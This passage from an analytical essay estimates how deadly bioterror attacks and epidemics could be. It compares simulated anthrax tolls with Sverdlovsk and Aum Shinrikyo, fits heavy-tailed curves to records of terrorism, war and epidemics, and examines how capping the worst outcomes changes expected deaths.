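For years modelers had an inflated death toll for the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which made their simulations look closer to reality than they were. The Jewish Virtual Library reproduces a 1991 estimate of 400 to 1,200 deaths, six to 18 times the 66 that Meselson and colleagues documented in 1994. The same page cites a 1972 study that estimated more than 600,000 deaths from an attack on New York.

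By the corrected count, the base case of Wein and colleagues has 15,000 to 19,000 times as many infections as Sverdlovsk, but its death rate among the infected is eight to ten times lower. The base case therefore has more deaths only because the release infects more people.

The Sverdlovsk leak can't be used to check the modeled number of infections because nobody measured how much anthrax escaped. Meselson and colleagues could only estimate the amount from the victims, and they judged it to be small, far less than models of city attacks assume. The 66 deaths could have come from a tiny leak of a very infectious agent or a larger leak of a less infectious one, which would imply very different tolls for a big attack.

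The accident is more useful for the timing and the death rate. New cases appeared for nearly six weeks, which suggests that many infected people could still benefit from antibiotics days or weeks after a release. The death rate of 67% to 86% is also well above the 40% of casualties who die in the older WHO scenario for a large city. *Modeling Tool for Decision Support during Early Days of an Anthrax Event* (Rainisch, Meltzer and colleagues, 2017) applies the pattern of cases to emergency planning, with a tool that projects the final size of an outbreak from the first three days of case counts accurately enough for decisions. But the researchers tested it on simulated events that resemble Sverdlovsk, which doesn't show how it would perform in a real attack of another kind.

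### Explanations for the gap

Idealized assumptions explain part of the 1,900-fold gap. Weather changes OTA's estimate of anthrax deaths by a factor of about seven. In outdoor field trials, several models of how gas spreads gave results that were too high or too low by up to a factor of five. Even if both effects acted in the same direction, together they would account for a factor of only about 35. The assumption of very efficient delivery could account for much more, but no public test has measured how much.

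Poor execution can reduce an attack's toll to zero, as in Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the cult's anthrax was close to a strain used to vaccinate animals. Partial failures matter more for estimating severity, because they are counted as successful attacks. The Tokyo attack, which used impure sarin and crude methods, killed far fewer people than the 5,700 in the planning scenario. Poor execution is the most convincing explanation for the gap between predicted and actual tolls in attacks by groups, but it does not apply to Sverdlovsk, where the release was accidental.

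Better medical care cannot account for the gap between simulated and real death tolls. More than 33,000 people took preventive antibiotics after the anthrax letters of 2001, according to *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, but most had probably inhaled no spores. If all 28 people with positive nasal swabs in the Senate building had died, the toll would have been 33 instead of five. Swabs miss some exposures, so the true benefit may have been larger. But the toll simulated by Wein and colleagues already accounts for antibiotics and hospital care, and Sverdlovsk had no warning and a worse response.

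The simulation's 123,400 deaths are about 25,000 times the five deaths from the 2001 anthrax letters, but the letters reached mailrooms and offices, not a whole city. Their small toll therefore does not contradict the warning in *Use of Anthrax Vaccine in the United States* (2019) that a release over a densely populated area could cause mass casualties.

Modelers also choose which attacks to simulate. Wein and colleagues wanted to compare emergency responses, and an attack that made ten people ill would not have tested any of them. Simulations of modest attacks also have less reason to be published, so the published tolls reflect bad cases rather than likely ones. The size of this effect can't be measured without knowing which simulations went unpublished. The most alarming figures then tend to be repeated most widely. For example, a physician at a US drug review repeated a government commission's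 warning that an anthrax attack could kill more Americans than the Second World War, in which about 400,000 died.

### Typical attacks and competent attacks

Some analysts conclude that the models greatly overstate the harm from real attacks. The evidence is strongest for small groups, whose biological attempts mostly failed and whose sarin attacks killed far fewer people than planners feared. Using 100,000 deaths as the average for successful anthrax attacks assumes that every attacker performs as well as the simulated one.

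Others think the record understates what a competent attacker could do. The chemical attacks by states did reach the modeled range, and an accidental leak at Sverdlovsk killed 66 people. WHO's 2004 edition takes a middle position, noting that armies and groups have "only rarely" used such weapons and that their makers face many difficulties, but placing the possible harm anywhere between "relative insignificance" and mass destruction.

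These views concern different parts of the severity distribution, so they conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a few successful attacks kill 123,400 people each, as in the base case of Wein and colleagues, and the rest kill ten. If one successful attack in 1,000 is the larger kind, the average is about 130 deaths. If one in ten is, the average is about 12,300. The typical attack kills ten people in both cases, so a record of typical attacks would look the same.

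The historical record provides very little evidence about the size of that deadly share. None of the four well-documented successful attacks by groups came near the modeled tolls, but that would happen about 66% of the time if one success in ten were of the deadly kind, and 41% of the time if one in five were. These figures also treat the four attacks as independent attempts at mass killing, which they were not.

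## Fitting a tail to the record of terrorism, war and epidemics

Four successful attacks are too few to show how often an attack reaches the tolls that simulations predict. Statisticians have looked for an answer in records of thousands of terrorist attacks, hundreds of wars and several dozen epidemics. They fit a curve to the largest events in a record and use it to estimate the chance of an event at least as large as the worst so far.

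### Estimating the tail exponent

The estimate starts from a threshold m, the smallest event that counts as part of the tail. For a given m, the standard estimate of the tail exponent is

α = n / Σ ln(x/m),

where n is the number of events of size m or more and the sum runs over their sizes x. The logarithm measures how far each event lies above the threshold, so a record with more events far above it gives a smaller α. Suppose five attacks kill 11, 13, 16, 25 and 100 people, and m is 10. The logarithms add up to 4.05, so α is 5/4.05, or 1.24. If the worst of the five had killed 1,000 people, the sum would be 6.35 and α would be 0.79. That one event would have moved the estimate from a finite mean to an infinite one.

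The standard error of the estimate is about α/√n, which is 0.55 for the five attacks and 0.04 for 1,000 attacks with α = 1.4. In a large record, mistakes in individual tolls matter little, because doubling one event's toll adds only 0.69 to a sum of logarithms of several hundred. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, warn against the older method of fitting a straight line to the logarithmic plot by least squares, which gives a biased exponent.

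Choosing m is harder. Clauset and Woodard use a method from the power-law paper by Clauset and colleagues. The method tries many values of m, fits α for each, and keeps the m with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of the data and the fitted curve. The gap widens if m is too low, because the fit then includes small events that do not follow the Pareto pattern, or too high, because so few events remain that chance scatter is larger.

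Even the smallest gap may be too large for the curve to fit well. To check, analysts generate many artificial records from the fitted curve and measure the gap in each. The p-value is the share of these records whose gap is at least as large as the real one. A p-value near zero is evidence against the Pareto curve. A high p-value is only weak evidence for it when the record is short, because almost any curve would pass the test.

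The standard error above is calculated as if m were known. To include the uncertainty about m, analysts use a bootstrap, which *Fitting heavy tailed distributions* (2014) describes. They draw a new record of the same length at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and estimate m and α again. They do this thousands of times, and the spread of the estimates measures their uncertainty.

A likelihood-ratio test then compares the Pareto curve with alternatives such as the lognormal by calculating how probable the observed events are under each fitted curve. If the difference in probability could be due to chance, the data don't show which curve fits better.

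### Terrorism

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted the tail to a database of terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. Of the 9,101 attacks that killed anyone, 547 killed at least 12 people, and the tail formed by these 547 has α = 1.38 (they report the density exponent, 2.38). In most two-year periods before 1998 α was close to 1, and afterwards it was about 1.5. The shift came when the database began to include many more domestic attacks, so it probably reflects a change in the records rather than in terrorism.

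Clauset and Woodard extended the data through 2007 and used the record to estimate the chance of an attack at least as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count. They left that attack out of the fit, so the largest remaining was a bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people. With α = 1.4 and m = 10, the chance that an attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The record has 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, so the expected number that kill at least 2,749 is 994/2,600, or 0.38. The chance of at least one in the 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

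The bootstrap gives a probability of 30% if m stays at ten and 35% if the program re-estimates it each time. Two other curves that fall faster in the far tail give lower figures, 19% for the stretched exponential and 11% for the lognormal. The 90% intervals of these four estimates run from 6% to 67%, so the probability is known only roughly. Clauset and Woodard conclude that the attack was not a statistical outlier, which holds under every curve.

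The result also depends on the threshold. Starting the curve at one death instead of ten would lower the chance to 18%. With α = 1.4, a curve starting at one death puts only 4.0% of deadly attacks at ten deaths or more, while the actual share was 7.5%.

The likelihood-ratio test could not distinguish the Pareto curve from the lognormal or the stretched exponential. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had earlier rejected the lognormal with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but that is weak evidence compared with testing two curves directly against each other on the same events. The choice of curve matters most for the largest attacks. The Pareto curve makes an attack with 2,749 deaths three times as likely as the lognormal does, and the gap widens for deadlier attacks.

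A second database, the Global Terrorism Database, gives a different exponent. Clauset and Woodard estimated a threshold of 39 deaths and α = 1.91. The fit was poor, which they attribute to reporters rounding death tolls. Many of the bootstrap records still gave an α near 1.4. The estimated chance of an attack on the scale of September 11 was 53%, with a wide interval of 12% to 85%.

Combining different kinds of attack hides differences between them and can change whether the estimated mean is finite. For attacks before 1998, which were mostly international, α is about 0.92 with a threshold of one death, which implies an infinite mean. For all attacks together, α is 1.4, which implies a finite mean.

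Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of an attack on this scale between 2012 and 2021. They estimated 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. Each range comes from the choice of curve. They assumed that the number of attacks would change but the distribution of death tolls would not.

When the paper appeared, other statisticians questioned its assumption that attacks are independent and come from a single distribution, according to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013). *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster in 1864 who, relying on history alone, would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were.

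Clauset, Young and Gleditsch offer a simple model of how a Pareto tail could arise. The potential toll of an attack grows exponentially with the time spent planning it, but longer planning also gives the police more chances to stop it. If the toll grows at a rate g and plans fail at a rate h, the share of completed attacks that kill at least x people falls as x^(−h/g), so α = h/g. If plans fail at 14% a month and the potential toll grows at 10% a month, α is 1.4. Anything that speeds up planning or makes it harder to detect would lower α and fatten the tail. The model is an illustration, and no one has measured either rate.

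### War

Tolls in war have a heavier tail than those in terrorism. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years with more than 3,000 casualties each. They describe the tail by ξ, which equals 1/α, so a heavier tail has a larger ξ and a smaller α. For the 331 conflicts above 25,000 casualties, ξ is 1.50 and α is 0.67. When they scaled each toll to today's world population, α was 0.63. For interstate wars, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch estimate an α of 0.80.

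Historical death tolls are rough. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million, and labels such as the Hundred Years' War combine many separate conflicts. To test how much this matters, Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly removed up to 10% of the large conflicts at random, and α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials. This is good evidence that random gaps in the record do not explain the result, but the test does not address systematic gaps, such as small ancient wars that nobody recorded.

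Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties came about 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one are weak evidence that the danger has fallen. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) similarly finds that the record fits a model in which the rate and severity of wars never change, and that it would take nearly 100 more years of peace to show that the calm since the Second World War is more than chance. The fit is surprising given how much weapons and populations have changed, but the record is short enough that it could hide a real shift.

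### Epidemics

The main fit for epidemics is in a 2020 paper by Cirillo and Taleb, which lists 72 epidemics that killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. By their central estimates, the Black Death accounts for 39% of all deaths on the list. Together with the plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS, it accounts for 82%.

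They estimate ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, from the 25 epidemics that killed at least 200,000 people, so α is about 0.62. One standard error either way puts α between 0.47 and 0.91. Two would allow values above 1, so the data favor an infinite mean but don't prove it.

They did not use the simple formula. They fitted a generalized Pareto curve, in which the share of tail events that kill at least x people is

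(1 + ξ(x − m)/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β is about 1.2 million deaths here. The curve bends near the threshold and approaches an ordinary Pareto curve far above it. The simple formula applied to the same 25 epidemics gives α = 0.40. COVID-19 entered the list with the 133,500 deaths recorded by April 2020. Adding it with 3.5 million deaths would lower α to 0.39, and with 20 million to 0.38. The choice of curve therefore changes the exponent far more than adding COVID-19 does.

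### The lognormal dispute

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the 72 epidemics and argued that the evidence for a Pareto tail is inconclusive. A lognormal curve fits the whole list from 1,000 deaths up, with a p-value of 0.94, while a Pareto curve fits only above about 33,000 deaths, with α = 0.34 and a p-value of 0.20. The Pareto exponent also rises with the threshold, to 0.45 above 360,000 deaths and past 1 at the highest thresholds, whereas a true Pareto tail would give roughly the same value at each. A lognormal produces this steady rise because its curve gets steeper as tolls grow.

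The Pareto curve fits the 21 largest epidemics as well as the lognormal does. To test whether this is evidence of a Pareto tail, Corral generated artificial records of 72 epidemics from the lognormal curve. The largest events in those records, 23 on average, also looked like a Pareto tail. The records also reproduced the other patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had cited, including the large share of all deaths that came from the single worst epidemic. If the mean is finite, that share should shrink toward zero as a record grows, but with only 72 events it does not shrink enough to tell the curves apart.

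The table shows how much the choice of curve matters. For epidemics that kill at least 200,000 people, it gives the share that reach each larger size, first in Cirillo and Taleb's list and then according to each fitted curve.

| | At least 10 million deaths | At least 100 million | At least 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded epidemics (25) | 24% | 4% | none |
| Simple Pareto, α = 0.40 | 21% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
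| Generalized Pareto, α = 0.62 | 19% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Lognormal | 18% | 4.3% | 0.7% |

The curves nearly agree up to 10 million deaths, where the record has several events. At a billion deaths, where it has none, the simple Pareto curve gives a chance five times as high as the lognormal does. The generalized Pareto and the lognormal stay close throughout, so for most purposes Corral's disagreement with Cirillo and Taleb is smaller than the contrast between an infinite and a finite mean suggests.

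Even under Corral's lognormal, an epidemic that has already killed a million people has an expected final toll of about 109 million. A Pareto curve with α below 1 gives an infinite expected toll. The 18 listed epidemics that killed at least a million people killed an average of about 21 million each. Corral calls the 109 million figure exaggeratedly large and takes it as a sign that the result may depend more on the model than on the data.

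Corral does think a Pareto tail is theoretically plausible. In a simple model of contagion, if governments and frightened people respond to a growing epidemic until each patient infects about one other person, the final death tolls follow a Pareto tail with α = 0.5. That is in the range of the fitted values, but the model is highly simplified, and α would be higher if spread were uneven, with a few patients infecting many people.

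The list is a bigger weakness than either curve. It contains only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 that began after 2007. Corral points to ten missing Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. He also found that the fits hardly change when he uses only the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, which suggests the gaps may be about equally bad throughout.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) built a separate record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and found α = 0.71. They left out epidemics that are still active, such as HIV/AIDS, and those that vaccines or treatments ended. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, but one curve fitted the intensities throughout. They estimate that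 an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now happens about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years around 1918, because fewer epidemics now begin each year. They estimate that one as intense as COVID-19 had been by 2021 happens once in 59 years.

### Deaths, deaths per year and shares of population

The studies measure different quantities, so their exponents are not interchangeable.

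| Record | Measure of size | Threshold | Events above it | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, 1968–2006 | deaths per attack | 12 | 547 | 1.38 |
| Terrorism, 1968–2007 | deaths per attack | 10 | 994 | 1.4 |
| Chemical and biological attacks, 1968–2006 | deaths plus injuries | 1 | 19 | 0.5 |
| Wars, AD 1–2015 | casualties per conflict | 25,000 | 331 | 0.67 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | total deaths | 200,000 | 25 | 0.62 |
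| Epidemics, 1600–1945 | deaths per year as a share of world population | 1 in a million per year | 151 | 0.71 |

Two epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list rank differently depending on whether severity means total deaths or deaths per year as a share of world population. The plague pandemic that began in 1855 killed 18.5 million people over about a century, and the influenza of 1889 and 1890 killed 1 million. But the influenza killed at least twice as large a share of the world's population per year.

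Converting a curve for intensity into a curve for deaths requires knowing how long epidemics of each intensity last. Marani and colleagues give no such conversion, so their 0.71 does not confirm the 0.62 for total deaths, although the two numbers are close. An intensity threshold also corresponds to different numbers of deaths in different periods. One death per million people a year is about 8,000 deaths a year today but was far fewer in 1600. A model of AI-enabled attacks that uses one of these exponents also needs its threshold and unit.

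### Choosing a record for a deliberate epidemic

No deliberate pandemic is on record, so any estimate of how severe one would be has to use a tail fitted to other events. Terrorism is an obvious candidate because its record reflects attackers' mistakes and police work, but only 19 (0.2%) of the 10,878 attacks with casualties in the 2007 study used chemical or biological weapons. The α for those 19 attacks is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2, and is fitted to injuries and deaths combined. The largest attack is the one on the Tokyo subway, with 5,012 recorded casualties, most of them mild, so this exponent mainly describes how many people report injuries after a gas attack.

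Clauset and Woodard estimated, for each type of weapon, the chance of an attack on the scale of September 11 during the 40 years. It was 37% for explosives. For chemical and biological weapons it was 2.3%, with an interval from zero to 8.5%. The estimate is low because such attacks were rare at every size, even though their tail was heavier. It reflects how seldom people used these weapons in the past, and it would rise if more people could use them.

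Harm grows in the same way in natural and deliberate epidemics. Once a disease is spreading, the toll depends on the pathogen and the response, and hardly at all on how the first person caught it. The natural record is also useful because one curve fitted three centuries of epidemics, even as their number rose and fell. If attacks only added more epidemics of the kinds that already occur, the same curve would still apply, but epidemics would happen more often.

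An attacker could change the curve too, by choosing or engineering a worse pathogen than nature usually produces, or by releasing it in several places at once. Other differences could make a release less deadly than the curve implies. Cirillo and Taleb's list starts at 1,000 deaths, so it leaves out outbreaks that stopped early, including SARS and MERS, which each killed fewer than 1,000 people. Many released pathogens might also stop early. The epidemic tail therefore applies only to releases that have already spread widely, and an estimate also needs the probability of a release spreading that far, such as Righetti's 20%. Medicine has also improved since most of the listed epidemics, although a new pathogen might have no vaccine or treatment at first.

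Natural epidemics are the better guide to the tail for pandemic-class attacks, and the terrorism record is better for limited ones. Neither can show how much more harmful a skilled attacker's pathogen would be than a natural one.

How severe an estimate looks against the historical record also depends on whether past tolls are scaled to population. Righetti's central estimate for an engineered epidemic, 2.5 million deaths, is higher than the toll of 64 of the 72 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list. After each toll is scaled to today's world population, 25 of the 72 exceed the estimate, so it looks less extreme. Corral doubts this scaling because the plague of Athens struck Greece, not the world, and because an epidemic's toll need not grow in proportion to the population.

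## How an upper limit on harm sets the average

A Pareto curve with α below 1 has an infinite average, but the average becomes finite once the model includes an upper limit on harm, such as the number of people alive or the value of everything the world owns and will produce. The average then depends heavily on where that limit is set, and past events give little guidance on that choice.

### The average of a capped curve

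The usual way to add a ceiling is upper truncation, which removes every outcome above a cap H and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they still add up to 1. If L is the smallest toll covered (m in the earlier formulas), the average is

mean = α·L^α·(H^(1−α) − L^(1−α)) / ((1−α)(1 − (L/H)^α)).

RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, gives the same formula in different symbols. When α is below 1 and H is far above L, the mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−α). With α = 0.71, raising the cap H tenfold roughly doubles the mean.

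The table applies the formula to attacks that kill at least 10,000 people, with α = 0.71. It is only an illustration, because that exponent describes the yearly death rates of natural epidemics.

| Cap on deaths | Median deaths | Mean deaths | Share of expected deaths from the worst 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 26,300 | 0.16 million | 34% |
| 100 million | 26,500 | 0.33 million | 61% |
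| 1 billion | 26,500 | 0.67 million | 80% |
| 8 billion | 26,500 | 1.24 million | 89% |

Raising the cap from its lowest value to its highest increases the mean almost eightfold but barely changes the median. With the cap at 8 billion deaths, only about one attack in 720 kills more than 100 million people, but those attacks account for 73% of the expected deaths.

The cap matters much less when the tail is lighter. For attacks that kill at least ten people, if α is 1.4, as found for terrorism, the mean is 35 deaths without a cap and about 30 with a cap of 1,000. In the heavy-tailed case, the mean depends on α as well as the cap. If α were 0.62 instead of 0.71, the mean under the 8 billion cap would be 2.8 million deaths.

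Analysts also have to decide where to put the probability that lay above the cap. Truncation spreads it over all the smaller outcomes. The alternative is to place it at the cap, as if every event that would have exceeded the cap had reached exactly that level. In the illustration, placing it at the cap instead of truncating raises the mean under the 8 billion cap from 1.24 million to 1.75 million.

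### The shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb take the world population of 2020, 7.7 billion, as the ceiling for epidemics. They point out that the largest tolls on record are so far below it that a curve with this ceiling and a curve without one look the same in any real data. They do not cut the curve off at the ceiling. Instead they transform each toll y into

z = L − H·ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

This hardly changes a toll that is small compared with H. The Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 138.7 million. Closer to the ceiling, the transformation stretches the scale, so that 3.85 billion deaths become 5.3 billion and the full 7.7 billion becomes infinite. The transformed tolls have no upper limit, which makes it legitimate to fit a generalized Pareto curve to them. Converting the fitted curve back to real deaths gives a finite average, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean because it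 is not visible in the data:

shadow mean = L + (H − L)·e^s·s^α·Γ(1 − α, s), with s = αβ/H.

Here β is the scale of the fitted curve and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which statistical software calculates. For the 25 recorded epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For all 72 epidemics on their list, the shadow mean is 7 million and the recorded average is 4.9 million. The shadow mean is higher because the curve allows for disasters larger than any on the list.

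Cirillo and Taleb's published parameters seem to imply a much bigger gap. With α = 0.62 and β = 1.17 million, the formula gives an average of about 57 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. If β is first reduced by 82%, an adjustment they define for the curve covering all 72 epidemics, the formula gives 20.1 million. That looks like the average for the full list, so the published 7 million looks too low by a factor of almost three.

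They checked their exponent, α, on 10,000 copies of the data, varying each toll at random by up to 20%, and it stayed below 1 in every copy. This check did not test the ceiling, H. If H were 770 million instead of 7.7 billion, the average would fall from 57 million to about 23 million.

### Looking for the limit in the data

A limit is sometimes visible in the data, because the exceedance curve bends downward near it. Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska (2006), in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution*, show how to estimate the exponent and the limit together. For daily changes in Amazon's share price from 1998 to 2003, the standard method gives α = 2.34, while the truncated fit gives 1.68 and matches the data much better. They suggest that the limit may come from the stock exchange's automatic restrictions on trading. Ignoring a real limit makes a tail look lighter than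 it is, because the shortage of very large events raises the standard method's estimate of the exponent.

This method's best estimate of the cap is the largest event in the record, which can never be above the true cap and may be far below it if the record is short. The limit is also hard to estimate for the tapered Pareto curve, which earthquake researchers use and which bends downward gradually instead of stopping. Kagan and Schoenberg (2001), in *Estimation of the Upper Cutoff Parameter for the Tapered Pareto Distribution*, found that the standard estimates of the curve's cutoff are substantially biased.

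Aban and colleagues also propose a test for whether a cap is needed. It calculates the probability that an unlimited Pareto curve would produce a largest event as small as the one observed. For Amazon's share price the probability is 0.7%, which is strong evidence of a limit. For the 25 largest epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list it is about 15%, which is not clear evidence of one. A truncated fit to the same epidemics would put the cap at the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths and lower α from about 0.4 to 0.2. That cap is too low for today, since the world's population is almost 20 times what it was then.

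### Reasons for a cap below world population

The best-known cap in pandemic economics comes from Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They needed an average loss to compare with the cost of building vaccine factories in advance, and they used the intensity curve of Marani and colleagues, which has α = 0.71. They set the cap at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year, the intensity of the 1918 influenza if it killed 100 million people over three years, which was the highest credible estimate they found. In today's population, that rate would mean about 140 million deaths a year. They assigned all the probability of more intense pandemics to the cap.

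Expected losses are $712 billion a year in their baseline, after putting a money value on each death. They recalculated them with other caps:

| Cap on yearly deaths | Expected losses per year |
|---|---|
| Half the baseline | $494 billion |
| Baseline, 17.8 per 1,000 people | $712 billion |
| Double the baseline | $836 billion |
| No cap short of human extinction | $1,486 billion |

Nearly all of the increase from removing the cap comes from deaths. Losses of economic output rise only from $112 billion to $118 billion, because output losses grow more slowly than deaths in the relationship that Glennerster and colleagues fitted to five past outbreaks. That relationship can't hold at the extreme, since it implies that a pandemic that killed everyone would cut the world's output by only half.

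Glennerster and colleagues call their cap conservative, and it is for their purpose, because they were arguing for spending money and a low cap makes that case harder to prove. But when estimating how bad an attack could be, a low cap risks understating the harm. The record since 1600 also leaves out worse epidemics. By the central estimate on Cirillo and Taleb's list, the plague of Justinian killed 29% of the world's population in two years, about eight times the cap, and even the low estimate is more than three times the cap. Historians' figures for the sixth century are very rough, but they are enough to show that the worst pandemic since 1600 is not a natural limit.

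A cap is better justified when a physical or biological mechanism stops the harm. Aban and colleagues mention forest fires, whose size depends on the available fuel. Limited attacks are similarly capped by the number of people within reach. For a known disease, the cap is the population multiplied by the largest share of people it could infect and the share of infected people it kills. If those shares were 80% and 2%, a pandemic could kill at most about 128 million of 8 billion people. This works only if the attacker is confined to known diseases with known death rates. Nobody yet has the evidence needed to set a cap for engineered pathogens.

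Public response is a weaker argument for a cap, because isolation, vaccines and fear make the largest tolls less likely but do not rule them out. The possibility that some people would survive any attack is a sound argument for a lower cap, but it has little effect on the mean. In the illustration, cutting the cap from 8 billion to 4 billion lowers the mean by less than a fifth.

The same problem affects estimates for AI-enabled attacks. If Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths from a deliberate epidemic is taken as the average, assuming that one such epidemic in 100 would instead kill a billion people raises the average to about 12.5 million. Whether to include that one case in 100 is a judgment about the upper limit on harm, and it matters more than most of the evidence behind the central estimate.

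### The dismal theorem

In the case of climate change, economists had a general version of this dispute. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes is unlimited, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman's argument starts with a quantity that multiplies the damage, in this case how much the planet warms for a given rise in greenhouse gases. People have to estimate it from limited data, so they are unsure how widely its possible values are spread. That uncertainty makes the tail heavier, even if the underlying quantity follows a bell curve, because very large values can't be ruled out. He then assumes, as economists often do, that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people, and that its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, the heavy tail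 and this assumption make the expected value of an extra dollar in the future infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no answer.

A ceiling on physical harm does not remove this problem. Consumption can't fall below zero, so the loss in dollars is finite, but the model assumes that the loss of welfare at zero consumption is infinite. Weitzman makes the model usable again by putting a finite value on avoiding the end of civilization, similar to the value economists put on small reductions in the risk of death. The policy advice then depends on that value, which he thinks is very large.

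Weitzman also argues that cutting off a distribution is safe only when its tail is thin. One summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the probability of a climate sensitivity above 10°C at zero. Weitzman's own rough estimate, which includes the further warming from gases that soils and permafrost release as they heat up, was a 5% chance of at least 10°C and a 1% chance of at least 20°C over about two centuries. He calls these figures extremely crude, and they come from averaging 22 studies that he treats as equally credible.

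In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that the dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. He showed this with a simpler model, in which the factor by which consumption shrinks has a Pareto tail and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. The expected loss of welfare is finite if the exceedance exponent α is greater than η − 1. For example, it is finite when α = 2.5 and η = 2.5, but infinite when α = 2 and η = 3.5. A heavy tail therefore produces the dismal result only if people also dislike risk strongly enough.

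Nordhaus also objected to what the welfare assumption implies. Suppose an asteroid might wipe out all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under the assumption, society should pay however small the chance is, even one in a number with many thousands of zeros. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's finite value for civilization has much the same effect, so the two disagree here mostly about whether the limit is an ad hoc fix or a sensible starting point.

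Nordhaus also objected on empirical grounds. He argued that evidence about ancient climates puts a secure, though high, upper bound on warming, and that the distribution of past collapses in consumption does not have heavy enough tails for the theorem to apply. He concluded that there was "no loaded gun" so far. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to the details of his theorem.

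Nordhaus describes a test that applies directly to attacks. An engineer setting building rules near an earthquake fault first ignores earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then only those rarer than one in 1,000 years, and so on. If the best rule soon stops changing, the remaining tail doesn't matter. If it settles slowly, the tail matters a lot, and if it never settles, no best rule exists. For deaths from a pandemic-class attack with α below 1, the average keeps rising as the cap is raised, until the cap reaches world population. Expected deaths are therefore finite and the dismal theorem does not apply to them directly, but the average depends mostly on events that nobody has seen.

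Not every decision depends on those events. Nordhaus notes that if no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they might not affect which policy is best, even if they account for almost all of the expected harm. For example, the value of a safeguard that stops only small, unskilled groups is the harm those groups would have done.

### Alternatives to the mean

If the mean depends on a cap that nobody can measure, other summaries might be more useful. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that an average cannot be forecast at all when α is 1 or less, and they treat it as unforecastable in practice when α is as high as 2.5. They calculate that when α is about 1.13, an average would need 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

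Three common alternatives are the chance that the toll exceeds a stated threshold, a high quantile, and the expected shortfall. The 99% quantile is the toll that only one attack in 100 exceeds. The expected shortfall at the same level is the average toll of the worst 1% of attacks. The table gives all three for the illustration above, with α = 0.71 and at least 10,000 deaths per attack.

| Cap on deaths | Chance of at least 1 million deaths | 99% quantile | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
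|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.1% | 3.0 million | 5.4 million |
| 100 million | 3.7% | 5.4 million | 20 million |
| 1 billion | 3.8% | 6.3 million | 53 million |
| 8 billion | 3.8% | 6.5 million | 110 million |

The probability of passing the threshold barely depends on the cap, as long as the cap is well above the threshold. Forecasters can also check such probabilities against events, since an attack either passes the threshold or does not. But Taleb and colleagues consider them essentially useless for managing risk, because they don't measure how far past the threshold an event goes. Attacks that kill at least a million people kill about 31 million on average under the 8 billion cap and about 2.9 million under the 10 million cap.

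The 99% quantile is almost as stable, and it also doesn't reflect how deadly the worst attacks are. It would be 6.5 million whether they killed 10 million people or everyone.

Taleb and colleagues prefer the expected shortfall, which insurers use because they have to pay for the whole loss. Because it measures the worst outcomes, it depends on the cap even more than the mean does, varying by a factor of 20 across the table, compared with eight for the mean. Its advantage over the mean is that this dependence is obvious, because the expected shortfall is clearly not the toll of a typical attack.

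Any of these measures that includes the extreme outcomes depends on the cap. Giving the probabilities for several thresholds and stating the cap separately is more informative. Under the 8 billion cap, the chance that an attack kills at least a million people is 3.8%. It is about 1 in 720 for 100 million and 1 in 4,600 for a billion. A reader who thinks a billion deaths impossible can then drop the last figure and exclude those attacks, which account for almost half of the average.

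## Measured losses from cyberattacks

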